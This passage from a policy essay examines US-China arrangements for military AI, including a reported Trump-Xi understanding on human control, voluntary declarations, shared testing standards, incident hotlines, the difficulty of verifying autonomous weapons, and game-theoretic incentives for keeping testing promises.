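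Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. He called AI "SI", short for superintelligence, as the administration does. Lawder and Chiacu quote him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later spoke only of launching a "major military operation".

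If people had to take part in any decision to fire, neither navy could leave an air defence gun on automatic, and the Pentagon would have to rethink the hundreds of thousands of autonomous weapons that Pete Hegseth wants. A rule that covered only the start of a major operation would let a general approve an invasion and then release 10,000 drones that pick their own targets. It would also not cover the frigate's mistake, because one ship firing at one aircraft is not a major operation, though it could lead to one.

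According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included the AI understanding. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails", but the White House had not answered a request for more detail when *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) was published. Yet on the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought", as *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (Anews, 2026) reports. The AI understanding may have come too late to draft, or the two governments may not have agreed on the wording.

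An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The agreement provided no way to check compliance and did not cover software that warns of an attack or helps to choose targets. But neither leader had much reason to break it, since neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. States have more reason to leave machines in charge of conventional weapons, because doing so can win battles.

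### Voluntary declarations and shared testing

In 2023 the United States offered a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy as an alternative to a treaty. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it promise to test AI for explicit, well-defined uses, to train people against automation bias, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

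The United States and China have stopped endorsing the texts produced by a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in 2023, both joined some 60 countries in a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the summit's text and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Signing these texts places few obligations on a government, so a refusal suggests that it wants to avoid even a political commitment.

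In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered more specific steps as ideas to examine rather than recommendations. Governments could publish how they test military AI without publishing the results, and could agree on common testing standards. Nobody could enforce the standards, but an official who wanted to finish a system's winter trials could cite them.

The drawback, as Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge, is that a rival that learns to test better may also field better weapons. A government has to choose between facing enemy drones that work reliably and facing ones that might attack the wrong target. Two navies could partly avoid this choice by sharing only tests for objects that neither wants to hit, such as airliners, ferries and hospital ships. Software that recognises airliners more reliably is less likely to start a war by accident, but it is not much better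 at sinking frigates. An enemy might, however, try to exploit it by disguising a military aircraft as an airliner.

### An agreement on incidents

Confidence-building measures make a rival's behaviour easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and provided for regular consultation. The two countries remained enemies and kept building warships.

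Such rules can also save lives after relations have broken down. China and India have agreements restraining troops along their disputed border. The agreements did not prevent the deadly clashes of 2020, but CNAS reports that both sides generally avoided firearms, which probably reduced deaths. Each side could also tell immediately whether the other was shooting.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar agreement for autonomous systems, with rules of the road for places where rival forces meet. They also suggest marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and closing some areas to autonomous systems. In the strait, the navies might keep uncrewed boats five kilometres from each other's ships, announce when an air defence switches to automatic fire, and report any unintended shot within 15 minutes.

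The announcement could matter as much as the telephone call. In the earlier crisis example, the admirals put the chance of a deliberate attack at 5 per cent and the chance of a software mistake at 1 per cent, so they were 83 per cent sure that the attack was deliberate (0.05 ÷ 0.06). If they knew that the frigate was on automatic fire, they might put the chance of a mistake at 10 per cent, and would then be only 33 per cent sure (0.05 ÷ 0.15).

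A dishonest government could exploit this by announcing that its guns were set to fire automatically, attacking on purpose, and then blaming the automatic setting. But the excuse would be hard to use twice, and a navy planning a surprise attack would not want to draw attention to its guns. A more ordinary obstacle is that captains dislike telling a rival how their defences are set.

### Why inspectors cannot count code

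Nuclear arms control relied on things that inspectors could measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They find no comparable test for AI. Even with full access to a model, researchers cannot yet explain its workings well enough to prove to every expert that it is safe.

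Autonomy is especially easy to hide. A drone that needs a pilot to mark its target can have the same camera, computer and explosive as one that selects its own targets. An engineer could turn the first into the second with a software update soon after an inspection. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved code and compare it with the code on a drone, which would reveal any change without disclosing the code. But this would cover only the drones they checked, at the time they checked them. If they checked 300 randomly chosen drones from a fleet of 340,000 and found none altered, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the fleet had been altered, which could still leave up to about 3,400 illegal drones.

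A rule that people must approve attacks is just as hard to check, because an inspector cannot see how carefully an officer read the file. Logs of what the software recommended and how long the officer took would help after an incident, but a government would have to trust a rival or a neutral body with its secrets.

Outsiders can see some signs of how much a state tests its military software, such as the number of testers, the budget for trials and the size of test ranges. These reveal little about a particular weapon, but a state that expands all of them is probably testing more. CNAS warns that promises of responsible behaviour are unconvincing when a government's actions contradict them. Chinese officials who hear Americans praise rigorous testing can also read that Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office by about half.

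Software also changes faster than states can negotiate limits on weapons. The Geneva mandate runs until 2028, while Hegseth wants companies to deliver their newest models within 30 days of release. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime.

### Agreements that need no inspectors

An agreement can last without inspections if neither side gains much by breaking it, or if a breach would be obvious.

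| Measure | What it addresses | What a rival can see | What a state gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Unreliable weapons | Very little before an attack | A weapon its rival has given up |
| Human approval of every attack | Unreliable weapons | Nothing without the logs | Speed, and attacks despite jamming |
| Shared testing standards | Unreliable weapons and pressure to field them | Ranges and staff, but not results | An earlier start with a worse weapon |
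| Areas closed to uncrewed boats | Misread accidents | Any boat that enters | Patrols in the area |
| Incident hotline | Misread accidents | Whether anyone answers | Little, unless it wants a fight |

Agreements to test weapons before fielding them are the hardest to judge, because the temptation to cheat depends on the weapon. In the earlier game, a state that suffered little from its own weapon's errors (*k* = 0.4) gained 0.6 by fielding early whatever its rival did, so it would have no reason to keep a promise to test without a penalty for cheating. If inspectors caught one cheat in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 6, twice what a state gets when both test. Cheap attack drones used far from friendly troops are probably weapons of this kind.

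The result changes in the version where being caught without the weapon is disastrous and *k* is 1.5. A state then does better by testing if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to test too. If an agreement raised each state's estimate from 40 to 60 per cent, both could finish their trials and neither would gain by cheating. Missile-warning software and air defences that operate near airliners or friendly aircraft are more likely to fit this version.

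A promise to test may not be enough to raise the estimate, though. Even a state that plans to field its system early gets 2.5 if its rival tests and only 0.5 if the rival doesn't, so it has a reason to promise that it will test too. A new test range or an invitation to watch a trial is better evidence because the state has to give something up to provide it.

The United States and China already have a communication channel they could use when an accident might be mistaken for a deliberate attack. They could agree to use it whenever an automated weapon fires without orders, and to hold a drill twice a year to measure how quickly each side answers, without either government having to give up any drones.
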